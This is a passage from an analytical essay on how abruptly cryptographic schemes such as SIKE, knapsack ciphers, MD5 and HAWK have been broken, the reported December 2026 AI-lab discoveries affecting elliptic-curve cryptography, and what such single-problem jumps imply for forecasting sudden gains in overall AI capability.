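Attackers broke 21 submissions during the first round, which lasted about 13 months, and 12 more over nearly five years after that. The risk of a break therefore fell from about 28% a year to about 6%. Some of that drop occurred because weak designs are broken first. But many of the designs broken early had never been tested by a competent attacker before NIST published them. The earlier estimate of their security was the designers' own claim. Breaking such a design in its first month corrects that estimate but is little evidence of whether cryptanalysis has advanced.

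Attention may also explain why the schemes NIST picked did worse than the average survivor, since more people try to break a candidate once it reaches the second round. Or NIST may have favoured efficient designs, which sometimes get their efficiency from risky structure, as Rainbow did.

The breaks varied greatly in severity. Bernstein's count groups ROLLO, which had about 70 bits of security left, with SIKE, whose keys a single processor core could recover in about an hour. Practical attacks are less common. Researchers had published them for 26% of the schemes in Fluri and colleagues' later collection.

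A shortage of attackers explains early breaks much better than late ones. SIDH, the protocol inside SIKE, was 11 years old when it was broken, and SIKE had spent more than four of those years in NIST's competition. That record still deserves some discounting because few people understood isogenies well, but less than the record of a scheme broken after two weeks.

### Steady private work, published late

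The best publicly known attack improves only when somebody publishes. Suppose a scheme starts with 128 bits of security, and a group of attackers improves its method by exactly four bits every year. The table shows what outsiders see under two publication policies. Under the first, the group announces only gains of at least 20 bits. Under the second, it stays silent until it can run the attack, which requires getting security down to 60 bits. After that it publishes everything.

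| Year | Actual cost of the attack | Published, gains of 20 bits only | Published, practical attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 5 | 108 | 108 | 128 |
| 10 | 88 | 88 | 128 |
| 15 | 68 | 68 | 128 |
| 17 | 60 | 68 | 60 |
| 20 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

If the group waits for a practical attack before publishing, outsiders see no progress for 17 years and then a drop of 68 bits. Hardware progress at 18 months per doubling would take 102 years to match that drop, which makes it a large discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. Yet the attackers never gained more than four bits in a year.

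Competition makes progress look less sudden. If a rival group improves by three bits a year and publishes every gain, the public figure will already be down to 77 bits by year 17. The first group's announcement then lowers it by only 17 bits, or about 25 years.

If attackers improve smoothly, as in this model, weaker versions of a scheme should fall first. At four bits a year, a group would have broken $IKEp217, the small version with a $50,000 prize, after about a year. SIKEp434 would have followed after 18 years and SIKEp751 after nearly 48, but all three fell in July 2022.

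If private progress instead removed a fixed percentage of the bits from every version, SIKEp751 would still have had 113 bits left when SIKEp434 reached 60. The actual attack left SIKEp751 with 47 bits and SIKEp434 with 43. Smooth improvement of either kind doesn't fit these figures, so somebody made a sudden discovery, even if it was an intelligence agency that made it before the attack was published.

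### What governments knew

The best documented secret concerns DES. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. The attacker takes pairs of plaintexts that differ in chosen places and tracks how the difference spreads through the cipher. Some output differences occur more often than they would by chance, and these reveal part of the key used in the last round. Wang's attacks on hash functions track differences in a similar way.

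Biham and Shamir found that many ciphers were weak against differential cryptanalysis but that DES was surprisingly strong. Their attack on all 16 rounds of DES needed 2^47 chosen plaintexts. When they replaced the fixed tables inside DES with random ones, about two million plaintexts were typically enough. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, explained that his team had known about the method since 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret because it would have worked against many other ciphers.

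The public learned of differential cryptanalysis in 1990, at least 16 years after its secret discovery. Until then, some outsiders had suspected that the unexplained tables contained a backdoor. Similarly, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973, but the agency didn't acknowledge this until 1997.

Flame, the spy software that investigators found in 2012, shows a much smaller lead. Its makers used a chosen-prefix collision in MD5 to forge a Microsoft signature, so that Windows computers would accept Flame as an official update. Marc Stevens detected the collision from only one of the two colliding files. Practical collision attacks on MD5 use just a few patterns of differences, so he could apply each pattern to the file he had, compute how MD5 would have processed the missing file, and check whether the two computations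 gave the same result.

The differences didn't match any published attack, so somebody had developed a separate method in secret. But Stevens and two colleagues had published a chosen-prefix attack five years earlier, and later reconstructions don't indicate that Flame's attack took less computation than the published ones. The secrecy hid a second method but had little effect on when MD5 became unsafe.

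These cases show that publication dates are an unreliable guide to when discoveries were made. They are weaker evidence that discoveries happen gradually, since IBM's insight in 1974 may have been just as sudden as Biham and Shamir's appeared to be in 1990.

### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In its press release, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency gave a new reason: AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. The timing was also partly due to a deadline in the agency's existing plan, which was only a month away (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

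That day the NSA, the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that eight technology companies endorsed a faster switch. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. NIST's break rates partly support that worry, although the few schemes that became standards may not share the average risk of those that survived round one.

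Reports about a pause in research conflict:

- On 30 November *The Information* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, such as factoring and discrete logarithms. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the article.
- On 6 December VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the Trump administration had asked the leading labs to pause such work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had.
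- Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report that describes a shutdown the NSA had already imposed.
- On 8 December the NSA pushed back against reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

The fullest account from the discoverers is the joint statement of 5 December, in which Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattices. The companies announced no pause, but they restricted access to the findings and are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

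### Why outsiders can't size or date the advance

The companies haven't named the affected schemes or said whether they both found the same weakness. The best clue is the NSA advisory's list of algorithms that system owners should look for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that the list covers every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and leaves out RSA. He infers that 256-bit curves have been weakened by an attack that runs on ordinary computers.

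The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objects that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms a decade ago, so its absence now is weak evidence of a new break. It is harder to explain in that way why Google's Chrome browser will, according to int08h, stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who says he was briefed, told organisations to assume that RSA is also affected.

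*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) repeats a rumour that a new algorithm lowers the security of an *N*-bit curve from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3. A 256-bit curve would fall from 128 bits to about 85, a reduction of 43 bits, or 64 years of hardware progress. Cook estimates that an attack would cost around $100 million, with a range from $10 million to $1 billion. These figures are consistent with VandeHei's report that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they could with enough computing, but so are many others.

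The date is just as uncertain. VandeHei reports that private talks between the labs and the government go back to the summer, and that progress on the mathematics was faster than expected. That progress could have come from one insight or a series of small gains. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact timelines. If they keep improving the attack before anyone publishes it, the public record will show all those improvements as a single step.

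The discovery might also be much older. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew of the attack in 2015. That year the agency dropped P-256, kept P-384, restored RSA to its list and advised vendors who hadn't yet switched to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. It cited progress in quantum computing. Wang finds this unconvincing, since a quantum computer would threaten RSA too and nobody was close to building one. He also asks how the agency could trust P-384 so soon after a surprise attack on P-256.

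That question has a simpler answer if Cook's rumour is right, because P-384 would still have 128 bits of security. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid". This is weak evidence against Wang's theory, because the centre belongs to GCHQ, a close partner of the NSA, and would have good reason to protect such a secret. If Wang is right, AI closed an 11-year gap between secret and public knowledge rather than finding something no human had found.

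### Which breaks remain abrupt

Joux's 2013 attack on discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic is the strongest example of a sudden break. Researchers had studied the problem since the early 1980s, so it hadn't been neglected. They measured progress by actual computations, which leaves little room to argue about labels. Joux's first record covered a field almost twice the size of the previous one in a tiny fraction of the computing time.

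The break of SIKE was also abrupt, because all its key sizes fell together. So was the break of the basic knapsack scheme, where longer keys offered hardly any more protection than short ones. Both breaks are less surprising given how few people were attacking the schemes, but the loss of security was just as large. The date of the knapsack break is less certain, because the NSA may have known of an attack before Shamir did. Kolata reported rumours that the agency had never trusted such codes.

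MD5 is a weaker case. Wang's team published collisions for four hash functions in one short paper, which suggests the team had been accumulating results. Dobbertin had also solved much of the problem by 1996. So the 27-bit drop in 2004 probably combines several years of work by at least two groups.

HAWK, Rainbow and the 13-round version of LEA all lost a lot of security at once, but few people had attacked them, and Rainbow had already lost an estimated 17 bits in 2020. Their breaks are better evidence that the targets were neglected than that cryptanalysis suddenly advanced. The discovery behind the December 2026 warnings could resemble these breaks or Joux's. Outsiders would need to know how much computation the attack takes at several key sizes, and see dated records of how the labs found it, to tell which.

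## How far an attack spreads beyond the scheme it breaks

The July 2022 attack removed about 204 bits of security from SIKEp751 but did not affect SQIsign, a signature scheme built on the same kind of curves. LLL, by contrast, has helped to break knapsack schemes, careless uses of RSA and small HAWK keys. Bits of security measure how much easier one problem became, but not how many other problems became easier too.

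### Reductions

A reduction is a procedure that solves one problem using any method for solving another. The pairing attack, for example, turns a discrete logarithm on a supersingular curve into one in a finite field, so a faster method for the field also gives a faster method for the curve. Joux's 2013 advance on fields of small characteristic therefore also weakened certain elliptic curves. The reduction doesn't work in reverse, so a new attack on the curves wouldn't necessarily help with the fields.

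Security proofs also show only that anyone who could break the scheme could solve some older problem. They don't show that solving the older problem would break the scheme. Fernandez (2026) notes in *Beyond LWE* that an algorithm for the problem underlying a signature scheme would remove the reason for trusting the scheme, but wouldn't by itself produce a forgery.

Nobody had proved that breaking SIKE required solving the general isogeny problem, which is to find an isogeny between two given supersingular curves. A method for solving the general problem would usually have broken SIKE, but the actual attack relied on the torsion points that SIKE published, and the general problem remains hard.

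Herlédan Le Merdy and Wesolowski (2025) proved in *Unconditional foundations for supersingular isogeny-based cryptography* that three central isogeny problems reduce to one another, so a polynomial-time method for any of them would solve all three. They include the general isogeny problem and the problem behind SQIsign, which is to find all the isogenies from a curve to itself.

A reduction can also enlarge a problem so much that a good algorithm becomes useless. On 6 August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose earlier work had inspired Shor, posted a draft describing a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. The problem is to find a hidden number from quantum states that depend on it. Oded Regev had reduced a lattice problem to it in 2002, so the draft raised doubts about the new lattice standards. Other researchers found a false step within days, though Simon has not withdrawn the claim.

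Subexponential quantum algorithms for the coset problem already existed, but a reduction can enlarge a problem so much that such an algorithm doesn't help. Regev's reduction turns a problem on an *n*-dimensional lattice into a coset problem on numbers with 4*n*² + *n* bits. The best known algorithm for the coset problem takes about 2^√*b* steps for *b*-bit numbers, ignoring constant factors. For 500 dimensions, *b* is about a million, so the algorithm takes about 2^1000 steps. An ordinary computer can attack the lattice directly in about 2^146 steps.

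Fernandez used the episode to work out how a genuine breakthrough on the coset problem would affect more than thirty other assumptions. Even a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem might not break ML-KEM, because the published reduction for structured lattices gives no guarantee at ML-KEM's settings. Fernandez also found that Chen's withdrawn 2024 algorithm would not have broken any key size in use, even if it had been correct.

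### Why the HAWK attack missed Falcon

Falcon, which NIST is standardising as FN-DSA, uses the same number system as HAWK. The sign change central to the HAWK attack therefore works in Falcon too, but Straznickas and Weis give two reasons why the rest of the attack fails.

The attacker needs the lengths and angles in HAWK's public key to write down one of the two sets of equations that define the smaller lattice. Falcon's public key is a ratio of two secret polynomials. Many different sets of arrows share the same ratio, so the attacker can't use it to write down those equations. Without them, the lattice has 2*n* dimensions instead of *n*, which is no improvement.

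The vector the attacker wants would also be too long in Falcon. HAWK's secret matrix has determinant 1, which makes this vector one of the shortest in its lattice. Falcon's has determinant 12,289, and the corresponding vector is 12,289 times as long, so it would be easier to look for the secret key directly.

The attack extends to some schemes that nobody has proposed. Designers can build a HAWK-like scheme from the *m*-th roots of 1 for many values of *m*, and a suitable symmetry exists unless *m* is 1, 2, 4, a power of an odd prime or twice such a power. Choosing one of those exceptions would avoid this attack, but a related attack would still reduce the dimension of the searches to about 72% of what the designers assumed.

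### A broad attack that saves little in practice

*The supersingular isogeny problem in time and memory p^(1/3+o(1))* (Wesolowski, July 2026) presented an attack that reduces the time needed to solve the general isogeny problem from about *p*^(1/2) steps to about *p*^(1/3), assuming that certain numbers split into small primes as often as random ones do. For a 256-bit prime, this means about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128. The difficulty of the general problem helps to determine key sizes for much of isogeny-based cryptography, so this attack is much broader than the one on SIKE.

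It is doubtful that the new attack has much practical effect. It needs about as much memory as time, and the formula for its running time omits a large extra factor. Before counting that factor, an attacker with *w* units of memory needs roughly √(*p*/*w*) steps, which is 2^96 when *p* is about 2^256 and *w* is 2^64. *Concrete Security Assessment of Isogeny-based Cryptography with the new Isogeny-Path algorithm* (Mamah, 2026) includes the factor and finds that the new attack doesn't beat the older, low-memory method at any practical memory size.

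SQIsign's designers were more cautious because they knew of several improvements to the attack. In *SQIsign*, Aardal, Adj and colleagues (2026) considered making the prime 50% longer, which would restore the old security level even if the attack's memory use were ignored. They called that an overreaction and chose a smaller increase, which makes checking a signature 1.5 to 2 times slower.

### LLL after the knapsack

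LLL's inventors designed it to factor polynomials. Adleman used it against knapsack ciphers within months of its publication in 1982. In 1985, Odlyzko and Herman te Riele used it to disprove the Mertens conjecture, a nineteenth-century claim about whole numbers.

LLL can also find small solutions to polynomial equations modulo a large number. Researchers were using it for this by the late 1980s, and in 1996 Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, made the method much more powerful. It breaks RSA when the public exponent is small and the attacker already knows most of the message. Suppose the modulus is 2,491, the exponent is 3 and the message is a three-digit number starting with 83. The encrypted message is 2,079. An attacker can find the last digit, *x*, as follows:

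1. The message is 830 + *x*, so (830 + *x*)³ − 2,079 is a multiple of 2,491. Expanding this and taking remainders gives *x*³ + 2,490*x*² + 1,661*x* + 781.
2. Multiply by 3 and subtract multiples of 2,491 from the coefficients. This leaves 3*x*³ − 3*x*² + *x* − 148, which must still be a multiple of 2,491.
3. For any digit from 0 to 9, the new expression lies between −148 and 1,805. The only multiple of 2,491 in that range is zero.
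4. Solve the ordinary equation 3*x*³ − 3*x*² + *x* − 148 = 0. The answer is 4, so the message was 834.

In the second step, the attacker searches for a short vector. The attacker writes the polynomial's coefficients as one vector, takes three more vectors that each contain a single 2,491, and uses LLL to quickly find a whole-number combination of the four with small entries.

With four vectors, the method works when the unknown part has up to about a sixth as many bits as the modulus. Coppersmith used higher powers of the polynomial to raise the limit to a third, or 682 bits for a 2,048-bit modulus. If a program encrypts a fixed sentence followed by a random 128-bit key, guessing the key could take 2^128 attempts, but the four-vector method finds it almost at once. Adding enough random padding to each message prevents the attack.

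Coppersmith also showed how to factor an RSA modulus from half the bits of one of its primes. In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues used a variant of this method to attack common security chips that saved time by generating primes of a special form. They estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit key from these chips would take about 141 processor-years, or roughly 2^63 clock cycles. Factoring an ordinary key of that length would take about 2^112 steps.

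LLL is still in use. In the 2026 attack on HAWK, Straznickas and Weis run it on each lattice before they start the computationally heavy searches.

### Differential attacks and the design of AES

Differential methods also work against many schemes, but they weaken some much more than others. Wang's attacks reduced the collision security of MD5 by 27 bits and of SHA-1 by only 11, and also broke MD4, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD. By 2024, Yingxin Li and colleagues had found a practical collision for only 31 of the 64 steps of SHA-256, a later relative of SHA-1.

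Later designers could test new ciphers against the attacks. AES's designers proved that any path of differences through four rounds changes the input of at least 25 table lookups. Each lookup has at most a 2^−6 chance of producing the output difference the attacker wants, so the whole path has a probability of at most 2^−150. An attacker would need more pairs than a 128-bit block allows. Analyzing AES with the idea that had broken other ciphers therefore gave its users a concrete reason to trust it.

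### Attacks as building materials

Pairings went from attack to useful tool within ten years of the 1991 attack on supersingular curves. In 1984 Adi Shamir had asked for a public-key system in which any name or email address could serve as a public key. Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin built a practical one from pairings in 2001. Since pairings turn multiples of points into powers, e(*aB*, *cP*) = e(*B*, *P*)^(*ac*). With small numbers, the scheme works like this:

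1. A central authority picks a secret number, such as 5, and publishes the points *P* and 5*P*.
2. A public hash function turns Bob's email address into a point *B*. The authority calculates 5*B* and gives it to Bob as his secret key.
3. A sender picks a random number, such as 3, and computes e(*B*, 5*P*)^3. This becomes the key that encrypts the message. The sender also sends Bob the point 3*P*.
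4. Bob computes e(5*B*, 3*P*). Both results equal e(*B*, *P*)^15, so he can decrypt the message.

The sender never has to look up Bob's key, though the authority can read everybody's mail. Pairings also made signatures shorter. A 2001 scheme by Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham needed about 170 bits for a signature, compared with 320 for the US standard at similar security.

Cryptographers found constructive uses for Kani's theorem much faster. Maino and colleagues ended their paper on the SIKE attack by hoping for such uses, and others proposed some within a year. The theorem lets anyone reconstruct an isogeny from its effect on enough points. This broke SIKE, whose users had to keep the isogeny secret, but it is useful in SQIsign, where the signer wants to reveal an isogeny as part of the signature.

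Early versions of SQIsign described that isogeny as a chain of small steps, so its degree had to be a product of small primes. Basso, Dartois and colleagues explain in *SQIsign2D–West* that the signer therefore needed a degree of about *p*^(15/4), or 960 bits for a 256-bit prime. Kani's theorem lets the signer instead send the images of a few points under an isogeny of any degree, and a degree of about √*p*, or 128 bits, is enough. Aardal and colleagues report that the change made signing nearly 20 times faster and verification more than six times faster. By September 2026, signing took 27.6 milliseconds on a desktop processor, even with the longer keys. A public key and signature together take up 283 bytes, about a twelfth of the total for ML-DSA.

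### Do depth and breadth trade off?

The table compares seven attacks. Where an attack affects several key sizes, it gives the loss for one of them.

| Attack | Depth in bits | Other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Kani's theorem, 2022 | 90 (SIKEp434) | A few schemes that publish similar points |
| Sign change, 2026 | 42 (HAWK-512) | Possible variants of HAWK |
| Joux, 2013 | about 95 (6,168-bit field) | Some pairing-based schemes |
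| Wang's differential attacks, 2004–5 | 27 (MD5) | Four other hash functions |
| LLL with Shamir's idea, 1982 | 25 (100-weight knapsack) | Many, including misused RSA |
| Wesolowski, 2026 | 43 on paper, perhaps none in practice | Much of isogeny-based cryptography |
| Shor, 1994 | 73 (RSA-2048, counting quantum steps) | Almost all public-key cryptography of the time |

Apart from Shor's algorithm, the most damaging attacks work on few other schemes, and attacks that work on many schemes tend to do less damage. A plausible reason is that an attack gains most from unusual information, such as the extra points SIKE publishes, and few other schemes reveal that information. A method that works on many schemes can use only what they have in common.

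Shor's algorithm would completely break schemes based on factoring and schemes based on discrete logarithms, because both problems can be reduced to finding a period. Running it against the keys in use today would require a larger quantum computer than anyone has built.

The apparent trade-off between depth and breadth could also come from the choice of cases. Attacks that are both shallow and narrow appear every month and are soon forgotten. A list of famous attacks leaves them out, so it would show a trade-off even if depth and breadth were unrelated. Seven cases are too few to correct for this, especially when two concern isogenies and two use LLL.

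The broad tools spread slowly. It took 14 years to get from LLL to Coppersmith's method and another 21 to get to the security chips. The MD5 collisions came 14 years after Biham and Shamir's 1990 paper on ciphers. Kani's theorem spread faster, partly because Maino, Pope, Robert and Wesolowski all worked on the SIKE attacks and then helped to write *SQIsign2D–West*. In each case, somebody also had to find a new way to put the problem into a form the tool could handle. Researchers had used LLL to find small solutions of equations since the late 1980s, but Coppersmith had to build a different lattice to double the number of unknown bits they could recover when the exponent is 3.

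## What single-problem jumps imply for AI capability as a whole

Each new use of LLL had to wait until somebody found a way of applying it. AI might be different. The same model can write code, answer medical questions and prove theorems, so a better way of training it could improve all of these at once. Somebody who expects AI capability to jump can argue as follows:

1. One idea has cut the cost of a software task by many orders of magnitude.
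2. The methods used to build AI may contain unused improvements that are just as large.
3. Such an improvement would carry through to aggregate capability, meaning performance over a broad range of tasks.

If all three premises are true, AI capability could jump. The first is true, since a single idea reduced the security of SIKEp434 by 90 bits. A forecast also depends on how often such drops occur and on whether the other two premises hold.

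### How often one idea transforms a task

By Grace's count, AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace. They include Egypt's first great pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. None of the ten was software. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped even ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition accuracy when AlexNet, the program that set off the deep learning boom, won a major contest in 2012.

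AI Impacts found ten clear jumps in 37 trends, but it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and in 2015 it offered a bounty for examples. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Adding SIKE and the knapsack would worsen the selection bias, because they are famous for collapsing.

The collection also gives very different base rates depending on whether one counts by year or by data point, so the historical record can't settle how likely a large jump is. Each year, an average trend had about 0.001 clear jumps worth over a century of progress, or a 0.4% chance of one in four years. But 1.4% of all new data points were such jumps. OpenAI has published a measure of progress for 13 models trained over roughly four years. If each model counts as a data point, the chance of at least one such jump is 17%, about 40 times the estimate from counting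 by year.

Most of the jumps were in things that few people cared about for their own sake. Of the 88 jumps of more than ten years, including the doubtful ones, 73 were in features of products, such as the height of buildings. Only two were in measures close to a product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per worker per day. Even nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. Cryptography is an exception, because the computing an attack needs is close to what an attacker cares about. Castryck and Decru reduced that computing without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

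Large algorithmic gains also occur outside cryptography. For *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT traced the history of 113 algorithm families. About half had improved little or not at all since the first algorithm in the family. In 14%, better algorithms had contributed vastly more than better hardware.

Sherry and Thompson mostly compared formulas for the number of steps an algorithm takes, so their results depend on the size of the problem. Replacing a method that takes *n*² steps with one that takes *n* log₂ *n* reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when *n* is a thousand and about 50,000 when *n* is a million. Comparing formulas can also mean counting improvements that nobody can use, such as the 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

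Grace's earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), looked mainly at how well programs performed in practice, in areas including factoring, chess and machine learning. Algorithms contributed at least half as much as hardware to the gains in performance, and at most about the same amount. Most improvements were small, and together they produced fairly smooth progress from year to year. The two studies are compatible because a formula changes in one step when somebody publishes a better method, while a working program's performance depends on many methods and years of tuning.

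### Learning from data

A difference between AI training and codebreaking makes the second premise less likely. SIKE's public keys already contained all the information an attacker needed to find the secret, so only a method was missing. A language model has to learn facts about the world, and no method can extract a fact that isn't in the training data. Detecting a statistical pattern also takes a minimum amount of data. For example, telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes about 10,000 tosses, whatever method is used.

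The closest analogue in cryptanalysis is Matsui's attack on DES, which has to detect a tiny statistical bias. Matsui later cut the data it needs by a factor of 16, or four bits, and nobody has found a far larger reduction.

Current training methods may still be far from the limit of efficiency. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while large models train on more than ten trillion fragments of text, about 100,000 times as many. This suggests that learning a language doesn't require trillions of words, so a much more efficient method could exist. The comparison overstates how inefficient training is, though, because models store far more facts than any child knows and start without the results of evolution.

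Such a method is probably less likely to have been overlooked in AI than in SIKE or HAWK, which few people could have attacked and even fewer tried to. Thousands of researchers work on training AI, and a 1% saving on a billion-dollar training run would be worth $10 million. That much attention usually leads to gradual progress, as it did in factoring and AES, but Joux's attack on discrete logarithms was a jump that came after three decades of research. Most of the attention in AI also goes to variations on one design, the transformer, so researchers may have neglected alternatives.

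Measured progress is fast but consists mostly of small gains. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a 90-bit gain (90 halvings) would take 60 years.

In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes on the same hardware between May 2024 and March 2026. This 31-fold improvement took 77 records, so the average record cut the time by less than 5%. Many of the early records applied techniques that other researchers had already published, much as an attacker exploits an insight overhang.

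Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of the public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, and the two gains were largely independent. Cleaning and filtering text is a long series of small jobs, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden jump, though automated researchers might do them much faster. Patel and Han also warn that filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, and that much of the benefit of new recipes came from making very large training runs possible.

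Some ideas have a much larger effect at scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Their results, combined with estimates from other papers, accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, while Ho's group had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. Most of the difference came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing.

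The transformer is therefore the nearest thing in AI to an attack with a better growth class. But its full benefit arrived gradually, because computing budgets took several years to grow. Suppose an idea's advantage over the older method doubles whenever the budget grows tenfold. The idea gives no advantage at the crossover, where the two methods perform equally well, and a 256-fold advantage after eight tenfold increases. People who train a larger model each year will see this as steady progress. An equally good idea discovered today could have a much more sudden effect, because budgets are already enormous.

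### One task in a hundred

Suppose an office has 100 tasks that take an hour each, and a new idea makes one of them instant. The work now takes 99 hours, 1% less than before. If the idea had made that task only a thousand times faster, the work would take 99 hours and 3.6 seconds, so any further speed-up would save at most 3.6 seconds.

In general, if a task takes up a fraction *f* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

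1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), which is 1.01 when *f* is 0.01. This is why even a 90-bit break barely changes aggregate capability.

A jump in one task can affect the world more than that task's share of the office's hours suggests. People may do more of a task once it takes less effort, and hours are a poor guide to importance. An office that could suddenly read every bank's messages would have gained far more than 1%, even though it would be no better at its other 99 tasks.

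By contrast, a tenfold gain in training efficiency is tiny by cryptographic standards, only 3.3 bits, but it lets a company train a model as though it had ten times the computing budget, which could help with all 100 tasks. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, algorithms take about 27 months to improve that much. The computing used in the largest training runs has also grown at least fourfold a year, so the two together increase the effective budget about elevenfold a year. At that combined rate, a tenfold gain equals a little less than a year of growth in the effective budget.

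The table converts several gains into years of progress, using an assumed rate of 1.5 bits a year from better algorithms and another 2 bits a year from growing budgets.

| Gain from one idea | Bits | Years of algorithmic progress | Years of combined progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Thousandfold | 10 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| As large as the knapsack break | 25 | 17 | 7 |
| As large as the SIKEp434 break | 90 | 60 | 26 |

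A single idea would have to save 35 bits, a factor of 34 billion, to put AI ten years ahead of the combined trend. AI is already improving so quickly that it is very hard for any one idea to put it years ahead. But the same speed makes each year's progress larger, so a company that made that much progress overnight could have a large lead over its competitors while still falling far short of AI Impacts' threshold.

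### Pretraining loss in 2026

The best recent evidence of a sudden change in AI training is a set of pretraining loss figures. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct fragment a probability *p*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and the published figure is the average. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

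In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. If so, lower loss should help with nearly every task. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

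Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. In nine months at the new rate, loss falls by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. That puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. If the new rate lasted, it would be ten years ahead by about October 2027.

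Several models contributed to the fall, so this looks more like a new rate of progress than a single jump. Something similar happened with superconductors in the 1980s. AI Impacts found that the record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then rose by 5.7 degrees a year after researchers discovered a new class of materials.

The factor of seven also depends on how slow the earlier progress was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. As with a cipher that nobody has been attacking, a long quiet period makes the next advance look more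 sudden. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because it had kept falling before then. The article gives METR's range for OpenAI's acceleration as four- to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

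So far, the acceleration doesn't clearly show up in what the models can do, which is what matters for the third premise. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in two indices that combine results from many tests. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, a difference that loss doesn't measure.

Capability has also improved with little change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index, while o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that loss does not account for this stage at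 all.

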